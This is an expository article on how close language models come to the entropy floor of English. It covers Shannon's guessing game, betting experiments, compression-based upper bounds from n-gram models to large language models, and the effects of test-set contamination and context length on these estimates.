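# How far language models remain from the entropy floor of text

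## What the entropy floor of text is

A language model takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The higher the probability it gave to the one that actually follows, the better its score. Part of its average error comes from the model's own shortcomings, and the rest comes from the unpredictability of the text. A sentence that begins "She opened the door and saw" has thousands of sensible continuations, and even the best conceivable predictor could only assign each of them the right probability. The entropy floor is the average error that this predictor would still make.

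The word "entropy" comes from information theory, whose founder, Claude Shannon, estimated the unpredictability of printed English in 1951 by asking people to guess a text letter by letter. As Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) point out in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, developers now train large language models essentially to succeed at this guessing game. A model's score can therefore be compared with an estimate of the entropy of English, and the difference is the error that a better model could still remove.

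### Scoring a prediction

Language models work on tokens, which can be common words, pieces of rarer words, or punctuation marks. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token, and these probabilities add up to one. If the next token is $t$ and the model gave it probability $q(t)$, the score for that position is $-\log q(t)$. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a score of one bit, 1/4 gives two, and 1/1000 gives about ten. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, the score is zero.

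The average of these scores over a text of $N$ tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q(t_i \mid t_1 \ldots t_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower its loss, and developers then measure the loss on text the model did not train on. Arora and Goyal (2023) note in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that the training corpus is often so large that the model trains on each piece only once or a few times, so its loss on new text is almost the same as its loss on the training text.

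The loss also measures how well a model can compress text. Arithmetic coding uses the model's probabilities to compress the text, and the length of the compressed file is the sum of the scores, rounded up to a whole bit. A model with a loss of one bit per character can compress a million characters into about a million bits.

### Entropy, loss and the gap

Suppose for a moment that the true probabilities $p$ are available. The entropy of the next symbol is the average score of a predictor that uses exactly those probabilities:

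$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates entropy with a race of eight horses. If the bettor is equally likely to choose any of them, naming the chosen horse takes three bits. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64 for each of the other four, the entropy falls to two bits, because a good code gives the favourite a short name and the outsiders long ones.

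In text the probabilities change with what came before. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy of the next symbol $Y$ given the context $X$, averaged over all the contexts that occur. The entropy rate is the value that conditional entropy approaches as the context grows without bound:

$$h = \lim_{n\to\infty} H(X_0 \mid X_{-1}, X_{-2}, \ldots, X_{-n})$$

A model's predictions $q$ differ from $p$. In any one context its expected score is $-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$ splits this in two:

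$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's. Averaging over contexts gives

$$L(q) = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}(p_X \,\|\, q_X)$$

or, in words, loss equals floor plus gap. The gap can never be negative. This follows from the inequality $\ln z \le z-1$: applied to $z = q/p$, it gives $\sum p \ln(q/p) \le \sum q - \sum p = 0$, and the left-hand side is minus the divergence. The gap is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones wherever it counts.

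For example, a coin that comes up heads with probability 0.2 has an entropy of $0.2 \times 2.322 + 0.8 \times 0.322 = 0.722$ bits per flip. A model that predicts heads with probability 0.3 has an expected loss of $0.2 \times 1.737 + 0.8 \times 0.515 = 0.759$ bits per flip, so the gap between its loss and the entropy is 0.037 bits.

| Model's probability of heads | Floor (bits) | Loss (bits) | Gap (bits) |
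|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.722 | 0.759 | 0.037 |
| 0.50 | 0.722 | 1.000 | 0.278 |
| 0.01 | 0.722 | 1.340 | 0.618 |

The loss is highest in the last row, where the model gives heads a probability of only about 1%. Its loss is 6.6 bits each time heads appears, which far outweighs the reduction in its loss on tails.

These are long-run averages, so the loss on a short sample can fall below the floor. If ten flips all come up tails, which happens about one time in nine, the model in the second row scores 0.515 bits per flip. Measuring loss on text requires long samples for the same reason.

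### Nats, bits, characters and perplexity

Researchers report losses in several units. Losses computed with natural logarithms are in nats instead of bits, and one nat is 1.443 bits. Converting loss per token to loss per character is harder.

Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, over 925 stories from the online forum Reddit. They summed the scores along each story, plotted the sums against story length, and took the slope of the fitted line as the loss, which was 2.56 nats (3.69 bits) per token. Converting this to bits per character requires dividing by the average number of characters per token. That average depends on the model's vocabulary and on the text, so using a ratio from the wrong source can substantially change the estimate. Scheibner and colleagues measured 4.03 characters per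 token for narrative text with Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model in the same series, which would put the stories at 0.92 bits per character. Zhong and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 4, and a ratio of 3 would give 1.23 bits per character. The ratio of 4.79 that Scheibner and colleagues found for general web text would give 0.77.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here $e^{2.56} \approx 12.9$. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. Like the loss, perplexity depends on how the text is split into tokens. For example, two models might both compress a text of 4,000 characters to 3,600 bits, and so predict it equally well, at 0.9 bits per character. If one model's vocabulary splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800, their losses are 3.6 and 4.5 bits per token, and their perplexities are about 12 and 23. Comparisons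 across models therefore need a common unit, either characters or bytes. In plain English text a character is nearly always one byte, though accented letters and curly quotation marks take more.

### Why nobody can read the floor off real text

Nobody knows the true probabilities for text, so its entropy floor can't be calculated from them as the coin's was. Arora and Goyal describe the true distribution as the one by which human writers choose their next word, but a corpus records only the word that one writer chose in each place.

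Counting how often each continuation follows each context works only for very short contexts. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies this method to text that models produced, assumes an alphabet of about 45 characters. There are then about 4 million possible contexts of four characters and 8 billion of six, the length at which the paper's counts stop. With OLMo's vocabulary, there are already about $10^{15}$ possible contexts of three tokens, while its training text has only 4 trillion tokens. Most of those contexts are gibberish, but the number of sensible ones also grows fast with length, and a context as long as a page practically never recurs. Counting then underestimates the entropy, because a context that occurs once has only one observed continuation, which gets probability one and makes the text look perfectly predictable.

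By contrast, any model's loss is an upper bound on the floor, because the gap between them cannot be negative. Better models give tighter bounds. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, used this principle for their estimate and hoped that others would find steadily lower bounds. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimated the floor of recent web text by fitting curves to the losses of models of different sizes. The fit alone allowed a floor as high as 0.352 nats per byte, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached a loss of 0.334 on the same text, so they capped the range there.

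The loss does not give a lower bound on the entropy floor. A loss of 0.334 is compatible with a floor of 0.33 or 0.20. Arora and Goyal conclude that the corpus alone can never separate the two parts of the loss, and that doing so requires human input. But people are imperfect predictors too, so treating their guesses as the true distribution needs its own justification.

The upper bound also requires that the model be built without knowledge of the test text, as Brown and colleagues stress. Otherwise one could write a "model" that gives the test text probability one, score a loss of zero, and learn nothing about English. This is a practical problem for models that train on much of the public web. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took their test passages from an August 2026 web crawl and kept only pages dated that summer, which reduces the overlap with training data but does not exclude old quotations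 and boilerplate.

Treating the entropy rate as a property of "English" raises a further difficulty. The theorem used to estimate it from a single long sample assumes that the source's statistics stay the same over time, and *N-gram Language Models* acknowledges that those of natural language do not. This objection does not apply to the floor for a specified collection of text and context length, because drawing passages at random from the collection fixes the distribution, even if the floor's value remains unknown.

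### A calibrated model can be far from the floor

One could try to estimate the entropy of text from the entropy of a model's predictions, which can be computed without looking at what came next because the model outputs a whole distribution. Scheibner and colleagues compared this predictive entropy with the actual loss for four models. The two agreed closely at long contexts for three of the models, but for the fourth, Qwen3 8B, the predictive entropy was systematically too low. They add that one would expect this agreement if the models were very close to the true distribution, but that it has other possible explanations.

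A calibrated model's average loss equals the average entropy of its predictions, however far that loss is above the entropy floor. A model is calibrated if, among all the places where it outputs some distribution $q$, the next tokens occur in the proportions $q$, so that seven in ten of the tokens it rates at 70% appear. Its average loss over those places is then $-\sum_y q(y) \log q(y)$, which is the entropy of $q$.

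Consider a source that emits the letters A and B and repeats the previous letter with probability 0.8. Over a long stretch, half the letters are A. A predictor that ignores the context and always outputs 50/50 is perfectly calibrated, and its predictive entropy and loss are both one bit. But a predictor that uses the previous letter faces the biased coin from before, with a floor of 0.722 bits. The 50/50 predictor is therefore 0.278 bits above the floor, and you can't detect this gap from its output alone. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the equivalent for text, a predictor that always outputs the overall frequencies of the tokens. They also show that a calibrated model's gap equals the conditional mutual information $I(Y; X \mid q_X)$, which is the information about the next token that is present in the context but missing from the prediction.

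Real models are surprisingly similar to this case. The same researchers fitted corrections to 45 public models, using each model's output probabilities but not the text. On held-out passages, the corrections lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. For Pythia-70M, a very small research model, the best correction lowered the loss by 0.0036 bits per byte, while they estimated the model's gap to the floor at about 0.63 bits per byte. They acknowledge that a better correction might lower the loss further, so the test does not prove that calibration is near perfect. Still, missing information accounted for almost all of the error that anyone could identify.

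### What the floor depends on

Different kinds of text have different floors. Zhong and colleagues found that loss rose from children's stories through fiction to modern poetry, and Scheibner and colleagues likewise found higher loss per character on poems than on web pages or Wikipedia. Scheibner and colleagues caution that the models' training data may explain part of such a difference. Two samples of web text can also have different floors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate a floor of 0.385 nats per byte for C4, a cleaned collection of web pages from 2019, and 0.317 for the pages from 2026. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, but all five large models they ran on both samples had lower loss on the newer one.

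A longer context can lower the floor but can't raise it, because a predictor can always ignore the extra text. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on web text was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off, whereas the loss on poetry seemed to reach a plateau. They consider it possible that the entropy rate of some text falls to zero as the context grows without limit, though the decline is much slower than earlier data had suggested. A floor is therefore incomplete without a stated context length. Kimi-K2-Base, a large open model, had a loss of 0.49 bits per byte on the 2026 web pages with up to 1,024 tokens of text, and 0.64 on educational web pages with at most 512 bytes. Because both the text and the context differed, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a separate floor for each setting.

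Finally, the floor depends on what information the ideal predictor has. Imagine that someone picks one of two coins at random, one with a 0.2 chance of heads and the other 0.8, and flips it repeatedly. If the predictor is given the coin's identity, the floor is 0.722 bits per flip from the start. Otherwise, it is one bit for the first flip and 0.904 for the second, and it falls toward 0.722 as the flips reveal which coin it is. Long documents may work similarly, with the early pages gradually revealing the author, subject and style. If so, giving the predictor the author and date in advance would lower the floor at once. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) explains the slow decline at long contexts by this kind of uncertainty, in its case about which grammar the text follows.

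*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor of a task into a "resolvable" part, which additional context reduces, and a "subjective" part, which remains however much context is added. Neither a larger model nor richer context can bring the loss below the subjective part.

The definition of the entropy floor puts no limit on the predictor's computing power. The digits of π have zero entropy for an ideal predictor that has seen the start of the sequence. A predictor that can neither calculate nor remember the digits has a loss of 3.3 bits per digit, all of which counts toward its gap from the floor.

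## Estimates from people who guess and bet on the next letter

Counting letter sequences works only for very short contexts, so researchers turned to people. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) first used published frequency tables to estimate the entropy of the next letter in English. It is 4.03 bits for a predictor that knows only how common each letter is, 3.32 bits for one that also sees the previous letter, and about 3.1 bits for one that sees the previous two. The tables did not cover longer sequences, but English speakers know the language's words, idioms and clichés. Shannon's new method therefore used a person as the predictor and estimated the entropy from the person's mistakes.

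### Shannon's guessing game

The game uses 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space, and ignores punctuation and capitals. A person sees the text so far and guesses the next symbol until they get it right, and the experimenter records the number of tries for each symbol. In a sample round of 102 symbols, Shannon's guesser was right on the first try 79 times and on the second try 8 times, and needed more than five tries only 8 times. Mistakes were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables.

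The game turns a passage into a row of numbers, mostly ones. These numbers contain all the information in the passage, which Shannon explained by imagining an identical twin of the guesser. The twin makes the same guesses in the same order when given the same preceding text, and so can recover the passage from the numbers alone. If the first number is 3, the first letter is the twin's third guess. The twin then knows what the guesser knew before the second letter, so the second number identifies that letter, and so on. Since the text and the numbers determine each other, they have the same entropy.

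For the main experiment, Shannon picked 100 passages of 15 letters at random from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a 1948 biography by Dumas Malone. The guesser worked through each passage from its first letter, which gave 100 results for every context length up to 14 letters. For contexts of zero and one letter, Shannon calculated from frequency tables how an ideal guesser would do. In a further test, the guesser was given 100 letters of preceding text. The guesser could consult a dictionary, a list of common words and tables of letter frequencies. The first guess was right 47 times out of 100 with three letters of context and 80 times out of 100 with 100 letters.

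### Two bounds from the guess counts

Let $q_i$ be the share of letters that the guesser gets at the $i$-th try. Shannon proved that if the guesser is ideal, the entropy $F$ of the next letter, at the given context length, lies between two sums:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i \log_2 q_i$$

Here $q_{28}$ is zero. The table works both sums out for an invented guesser who never needs more than four tries.

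| Try $i$ | Share $q_i$ | $-q_i\log_2 q_i$ | $i(q_i-q_{i+1})$ | $i(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.360 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.411 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.332 | 0.15 | 0.238 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.216 | 0.20 | 0.400 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.319 | 1.00 | 0.738 |

The entropy is therefore between 0.74 and 1.32 bits per letter. Two different texts would produce these counts. In one, every letter is equally hard to guess, with a 70% chance that the first choice is right, 15% for the second, 10% for the third and 5% for the fourth. That text has an entropy of 1.32 bits. In the other, 55% of the letters are certain, 10% are an even choice between two options, 15% among three and 20% among four. Its entropy is 0.74 bits. The counts are the same because they record the order of the guesser's preferences but not their strength.

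The upper bound holds because the guess numbers have the same entropy as the text, and treating them as independent draws can only raise the estimate. For the lower bound, let $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$ be the probabilities of an ideal guesser's choices at one place in the text. This distribution is always a mixture of even choices, as in the 0.74-bit text. With probability $i(p_i - p_{i+1})$, the letter is an even choice among the first $i$ options, which has an entropy of $\log_2 i$. A mixture has at least the average entropy of its parts, so the entropy at that place is at least the sum of $i(p_i - p_{i+1})\log_2 i$. Averaging over all places turns each $p_i$ into $q_i$.

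At 100 letters of context, Shannon's counts gave a lower bound of 0.6 and an upper bound of 1.3 bits per character. These figures are rough. He showed that the true bounds can only fall as the context grows, but his estimate of the upper bound rose from 2.2 bits at five letters of context to 2.8 at six, then dropped to 1.8 at seven. In the raw counts at 100 letters, more than half of the upper bound comes from the 13 letters that took more than two guesses.

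### When the guesser is not ideal

The upper bound holds even when people guess poorly. They need more tries, which raises the bound, so it stays above the true entropy.

The proof of the lower bound, however, assumes that the guesser always names the most probable letter first. Poor guessing raises the lower figure as well, and can push it above the true entropy. For example, a text that repeats ABABAB has zero entropy, but a guesser who has not noticed the pattern and always tries A before B needs one try for half the letters and two for the rest. Both formulas then give exactly one bit per letter.

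Shannon's lower figure is a lower bound on the loss of a predictor that uses only what the guesser noticed, provided the guesser made the best use of it. That loss is only an upper bound on the entropy. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) quotes the information theorists Thomas Cover and Roger King, who called the figure a "lower bound to an upper bound" and thought it of limited meaning for that reason.

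Shannon knew that human guessers fall short of the ideal guesser his lower bound assumes. The possible next letters in real text are not equally likely, so the entropy lies some way above the bound an ideal guesser would produce. His rough calculations, which he did not publish, suggested that this margin more than made up for human error. That depends on how far human guessers are from ideal, which the guess counts do not measure. Entropy is the same whether one predicts text forwards or backwards, and Shannon's guesser, who found guessing backwards much harder, still got 66 of 101 letters at the first try, against 70 going forwards. This small test is mildly reassuring, though a person could miss the same pattern in both directions.

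### Narrowing the range by simulation

In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney tried to find where the entropy of English lies between Shannon's two bounds. He recomputed the bounds from Shannon's counts at 100 letters and got 0.65 and 1.24 bits. The counts come from only 100 trials and have gaps (for instance, no letter took exactly three tries), so he also smoothed them by averaging neighbouring values, which moved the bounds to 0.68 and 1.43 bits.

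Mahoney then had a small neural network play the game, predicting each character from the previous five. The network gives every letter a probability, so its loss is easy to measure, and ranking the letters by probability shows how many guesses it would need. Mahoney could therefore compare the loss with the bounds computed from the guesses. The loss was 91% of the way from the lower bound to the upper on the first 10,000 characters of Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, and 62.5% of the way on the full 731,361 characters. On *Alice in Wonderland*, lengthening the context from one character to five lowered this figure from 86% to 66%. Mahoney explains that a better predictor assigns near certainty to some letters while others remain hard to predict, which brings the text closer to the mixture that the lower bound assumes.

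Mahoney assumed that people's loss would fall less than 60% of the way from the lower bound to the upper bound, because people know about words and meaning, which this program ignored. The 60% point is 1.02 bits per character with Shannon's published bounds and 1.13 with the smoothed ones. Mahoney concluded that the entropy of English is 1.1 bits per character or less.

The 60% is extrapolated from a weak program, and on *Alice in Wonderland* the figure had stopped falling between four and five characters of context. Because the simulation relates the bounds to the program's own loss, applying it to Shannon's guesser estimates the loss this person would have had if asked for probabilities, and the entropy could be well below that.

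### Betting instead of guessing

In 1978 Cover and King asked people for the strength of their preferences as well as the order, by having them bet. A bettor starts with one unit of money and, before each letter, divides all of it among the 27 symbols. The stake on the correct symbol pays 27 for 1, and the bettor loses the rest. Someone who puts 60% of the money on the letter that appears multiplies it by $27 \times 0.6 = 16.2$. Because the shares add up to one, they work as a probability distribution $b$. After $n$ letters the bettor's wealth is

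$$S_n = 27^n \prod_{k=1}^{n} b(x_k \mid x_1 \ldots x_{k-1})$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log_2 b(x_k \mid x_1 \ldots x_{k-1}) = \log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n$$

The left-hand side is the bettor's cross-entropy loss, so faster growth of the money gives a lower upper bound on the entropy rate, as Cover and Joy Thomas show in *Elements of Information Theory* (1991). A bettor who always spreads the money evenly over the 27 symbols stays at one unit, which corresponds to $\log_2 27$, or 4.75 bits per letter. At 1.25 bits per letter, the money grows about elevenfold with each letter. The money grows fastest in the long run if the stakes equal the true probabilities, while a bettor who stakes everything on one symbol loses it all at the first mistake.

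Twelve people bet on 75 letters of *Jefferson the Virginian*, and their individual results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per letter. Two others bet on 220 letters of a popular psychology book and had results of 1.26 and 1.30 (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019, *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*).

Later works give two combined figures for the twelve bettors, 1.34 and 1.25 bits per letter, probably because they pool the bets differently. Suppose each person starts with a twelfth of a shared fund and bets alone. The best bettor soon holds most of the money, so the fund ends with about a twelfth of what that person would have made with all of it. Over 75 letters, this adds $\log_2(12)/75 \approx 0.05$ bits per letter to the best bettor's 1.29, which gives the 1.34 in *Elements of Information Theory*. The 1.25 that Teahan and Cleary report comes from a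 committee, which stakes a weighted average of its members' bets on every letter.

A committee can predict better than its best member if the members make their mistakes on different letters. Suppose one person gives the correct letters probabilities of 0.9 and then 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and then 0.9. Each person averages 1.74 bits per letter, but a committee that gives each correct letter 0.5 averages one bit. *On the entropy of the Malay language* (1981) reports a repeat of the experiment in Malay, and the results also support the claim that committees can do better than individuals.

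Mahoney points out that betting introduces its own error, because people tend to give unlikely events too much probability, as they do when they buy lottery tickets. This raises their loss, so the resulting estimate is still an upper bound on entropy, but a looser one than their knowledge of English would allow.

The sample was also only one sentence. To test how typical one sentence could be, Kontoyiannis (1997), in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*, applied an estimator based on repeated strings to five 75-letter stretches of Jane Austen. The results ranged from 1.25 to 1.84 bits per letter, though some of that spread must be estimator noise because the stretches were so short. Cover and King's sentence may have been harder to predict than most of the book it came from. With the compression program Teahan and Cleary used, the sentence took 1.73 bits per letter and the book's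 last chapter took 1.49.

### A larger experiment online

Ren and colleagues note that Shannon's only guesser was reportedly his wife. To get a larger sample, they put the guessing game on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, where 683 people made 172,954 predictions on 225 *Wall Street Journal* sentences averaging 151 characters. Each person had as many guesses as the sentence had characters, so only someone who guessed every character correctly the first time could finish it. Most sessions ended early, but the researchers still collected an average of nearly 2,000 predictions per position for the first 70 characters. They also tried the betting game, but most people gave up before the end.

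The share of correct first guesses rose from under 20% at the first character to nearly 80% at the hundredth. This supports Shannon's finding that people use long contexts. A 1998 experiment had cast doubt on that finding because its upper bound stopped falling at 32 characters. The lowest upper bound that Ren and colleagues measured directly was 1.41 bits per character, at the seventieth character. They also fitted the curve $An^{\beta-1}+h$, which falls toward the constant $h$ as the position $n$ grows, and got $h = 1.39$. A second type of curve gave 1.35, and a third gave 1.57, which they rejected because it was higher than the 1.41 they had measured.

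They had enough data to test how a smaller experiment would have turned out, by repeating the fit on random sets of sessions. With 100 sessions, the number of results Shannon had at each context length, the estimates averaged 1.34 bits, and the middle 90% ran from 1.12 to 1.47. With 1,000 sessions, the average was 1.41, and the middle 90% ran from 1.38 to 1.44. Small samples give lower estimates because they miss some of the rare cases where a letter takes many guesses. Shannon's 1.3 may be somewhat too low for the same reason.

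Their final estimate is lower, at 1.22 bits, and uses only the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per character. They argue that the entropy rate concerns the best possible prediction, so weak performances should not count. But each session is one person working on one sentence, so choosing sessions by their results also favours easy sentences, lucky guesses and people who looked the sentence up online, which the researchers could not prevent. This selection uses knowledge of the test text, which a valid upper bound does not allow, so the 1.41 bits from all sessions is the safer estimate.

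### The floor or human performance

A person's loss on unseen text, like a model's, is an upper bound on the floor. Shannon's 1.3 bits and the committee's 1.25 are evidence that an ideal predictor of Malone's biography would need no more than roughly 1.3 bits per character. The sampling error could easily be 0.2 bits in either direction.

These numbers are for edited prose. Shannon's guessers generally did worse on newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry than on ordinary literary English. The 27-symbol alphabet also matters, because Teahan and Cleary's compression improved by 10% when they converted ordinary text to it. A human estimate in this alphabet is therefore not directly comparable with a model's loss per byte on web pages.

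An estimate based on 100 letters of context is not the entropy rate, which is the limit as the context grows without bound. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg redrew Shannon's plot on logarithmic scales and concluded that the entropy rate of English is zero. Dębowski (2018), in *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages*, doubts that text could become fully predictable and prefers a version of Hilberg's curve that levels off above zero. Ren and colleagues found that their data could not rule out an entropy rate of zero.

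None of these experiments gives a lower bound on the entropy floor. Shannon's 0.6 bits limits how well a predictor could do with a human guesser's grasp of the text, and a predictor that picks up patterns people miss could go lower. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on recent web pages is 0.334 nats (0.48 bits) per byte, which is below 0.6. The model predicted different text with much more context, so its result does not refute Shannon's figure for Malone's biography at 100 letters, but it does rule out 0.6 bits as a general minimum for English.

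## Estimates from compressors and language models

Cover and King's bettors predicted at most 220 letters each. A computer can predict millions, so its loss gives an upper bound on entropy with far less sampling error. Between 1992 and 2023, the published bounds fell from 1.75 bits per character to about 0.7, although each came from a different text.

### How a predictor becomes a compressor

Researchers often report these bounds as compression results, since arithmetic coding can turn any predictor into a compressor. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols, giving each a share equal to its predicted probability. It keeps the share of the symbol that occurs, divides that among the possible second symbols, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the last interval is the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to the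 symbols that occurred. The compressed file is a binary fraction that identifies this interval.

A source emits A or B and repeats the previous letter with probability 0.8. A predictor that knows this rule and assigns A and B equal probability for the first letter would encode the text AAB as follows.

| Letter | Probability | Interval kept | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.000 |
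| A | 0.8 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.322 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.32 to 0.4 | 2.322 |

The last interval is 0.08 wide, and $-\log_2 0.08$ is 3.64 bits, the sum of the three scores. Every binary fraction that begins 0.01011 lies between 0.344 and 0.375, so the five bits 01011 are enough to identify the interval. To recover the text, another computer runs the same predictor, divides the interval the same way, and at each step reads the letter whose share contains the number.

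Brown and colleagues give the file length as $\lceil -\log_2 M + 1 \rceil$ bits for a final interval of width $M$, which is less than two bits more than the predictor's total loss. This overhead is noticeable for three letters but negligible for a million.

Conversely, if a program compresses a text to $\ell$ bits, one can treat $2^{-\ell}$ as the probability it gave to that text. By the Kraft inequality, these probabilities add up to at most one over all possible texts, provided the code can be decoded without ambiguity. So even a compression program that makes no explicit predictions gives an upper bound on entropy.

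### Three decades of falling bounds

Brown and colleagues' model predicted each word from the two before it, an approach they called "almost moronic" as linguistics. It used frequencies from 583 million words of news reports, legal depositions, parliamentary debates, office letters and other text. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, which contains 500 samples of American prose printed in 1961, totalling 5.96 million characters. The model had to predict all 95 printable characters, including capitals, digits and punctuation. Its loss was 1.75 bits per character, of which 1.61 came from choosing the words and punctuation marks, and the rest from spelling unknown words, capitalisation and spacing. The standard Unix compression program of the time needed 4.43 bits per character.

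Teahan and Cleary reached 1.46 bits per character in 1996 with a program that predicts each symbol from the previous five. Their test text was the last chapter of *Jefferson the Virginian*, the book Shannon had used, reduced to 27 symbols. Before any training, the program needed 2.40 bits. Training it on the rest of the book and the five later volumes of the same biography lowered this to 1.60. Replacing common letter pairs such as "th" with single symbols brought it to 1.49, and adding Jefferson's own writings to the training text brought it to 1.46. Adding the Brown Corpus instead, which is larger but unrelated, gave 1.48.

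The next large drop came from language models. In *LLMZip*, Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) used Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to predict part of text8, a collection of Wikipedia text stripped to lowercase letters and spaces. With up to 511 tokens of context, the model's loss was 0.709 bits per character over 4.57 million characters. The best conventional compressor they cite, paq8h, used 1.2 bits per character on all of text8.

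| Work | Predictor | Test text | Symbols | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 1992 | Two previous words | American prose, 5.96 million characters | 95 | 1.75 |
| Teahan and Cleary, 1996 | Five previous symbols | Chapter of a biography, 46,137 characters | 27 | 1.46 |
| Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023 | LLaMA-7B | Wikipedia, 4.57 million characters | 27 | 0.709 |
| Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023 | LLaMA-7B | *Legends of Texas*, 508,463 characters | 27 | 0.842 |

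The differences between these figures reflect the choice of text, the training data and the alphabet as well as progress. Teahan and Cleary also ran their program, untrained, on several texts, all in 27 symbols, and it needed 1.46 bits per character for the King James Bible, 1.60 for Jane Austen's novels and 1.90 for the Brown Corpus. The choice of text therefore made a bigger difference than the apparent progress from 1992 to 1996. Their training text matters too, because a program that has processed five other volumes by the same author about the same man has a much easier task than one trained on general news. The smaller alphabet also makes prediction easier, though Valmeekam and colleagues point out that LLaMA-7B learned from ordinary text and may do worse when capitals and punctuation are missing. These effects are too small to explain the whole drop to 0.7 or 0.8.

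Valmeekam and colleagues also show how much information Shannon's guessing game loses. They replaced each token with its rank in the model's list of guesses, as Shannon did with letters, and compressed the ranks with a standard program. This took 1.08 bits per character, compared with 0.71 when they used the model's probabilities in arithmetic coding. Part of the difference arises because the standard program is not the best possible code for ranks.

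Later models have scored lower. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 0.54 bits per byte for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3. Both figures are for excerpts from the Pile, a large public collection that includes much besides ordinary prose.

### Test text in the training data

A low loss on memorised text does not bound the entropy of English, and even a small amount of such text in a test set can noticeably lower the average loss. If a model's loss is 0.85 bits per character on new text and 0.05 on memorised text, its average loss on a test set that is one-tenth memorised is 0.77.

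Valmeekam and colleagues call their 0.709 bits probably optimistic, because text8 consists of Wikipedia articles and LLaMA-7B's training data included Wikipedia articles. They therefore repeated the test on *Legends of Texas*, which Project Gutenberg released in May 2023, after the model's training, and the loss rose to 0.842 bits. Memorisation is less likely to have affected this result, but the book dates from 1924, so the training data could have included other copies or quotations of it. The difference between the two results also doesn't measure how much memorisation lowered the first one, because folk tales may be harder to predict than encyclopedia articles.

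The same caution applies to the Pile figures, because researchers published the Pile as training data in 2020, years before either model appeared.

### Leaving out the size of the model

Decompressing a file made with LLaMA-7B requires a copy of the model, whose 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The Wikipedia text is under 5 megabytes uncompressed and about 0.4 megabytes compressed. Counting the model as part of the compressed file would raise the result from 0.71 to about 24,500 bits per character. The text would have to be about 11 trillion characters long for the model to add only 0.01 bits per character.

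Whether to count the model's size depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to save disk space must count it. An estimate of entropy can reasonably leave it out, because the entropy rate concerns an unlimited supply of text, and the model's fixed size divided by the number of characters shrinks to zero. Scheibner and colleagues add that an ordinary compression program must learn the language from the file itself, whereas a language model has learned it beforehand. They consider the second situation closer to what people usually mean by the entropy of English. For Teahan and Cleary's chapter, the difference was 0.8 bits per character.

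Including the model's size in the compressed length protects against contamination, because a program that has memorised the test text must store it, and those bits add to the total. If the model's size is left out, the entropy bound is valid only if the test text was kept out of the training data.

### Hilberg's conjecture

All these bounds are for a limited context. LLaMA-7B's loss on text8 was 0.914 bits per character with 31 tokens of context, 0.751 with 127, 0.724 with 255 and 0.709 with 511. If the loss keeps falling as the context grows, it could approach either a positive number or zero.

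Hilberg concluded that the entropy per character approaches zero as the context grows. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011), he based this on about a dozen of Shannon's estimates, which fell roughly on a straight line on a log-log plot. A straight line on such a plot is a power law, and the slope suggested that the entropy of the next character falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ characters of context. Summing $1/\sqrt{k}$ from $k = 1$ to $n$ gives about $2\sqrt{n}$, so the total entropy of a text would grow only as the square root of its length, and a book four times as long would contain only twice as much information.

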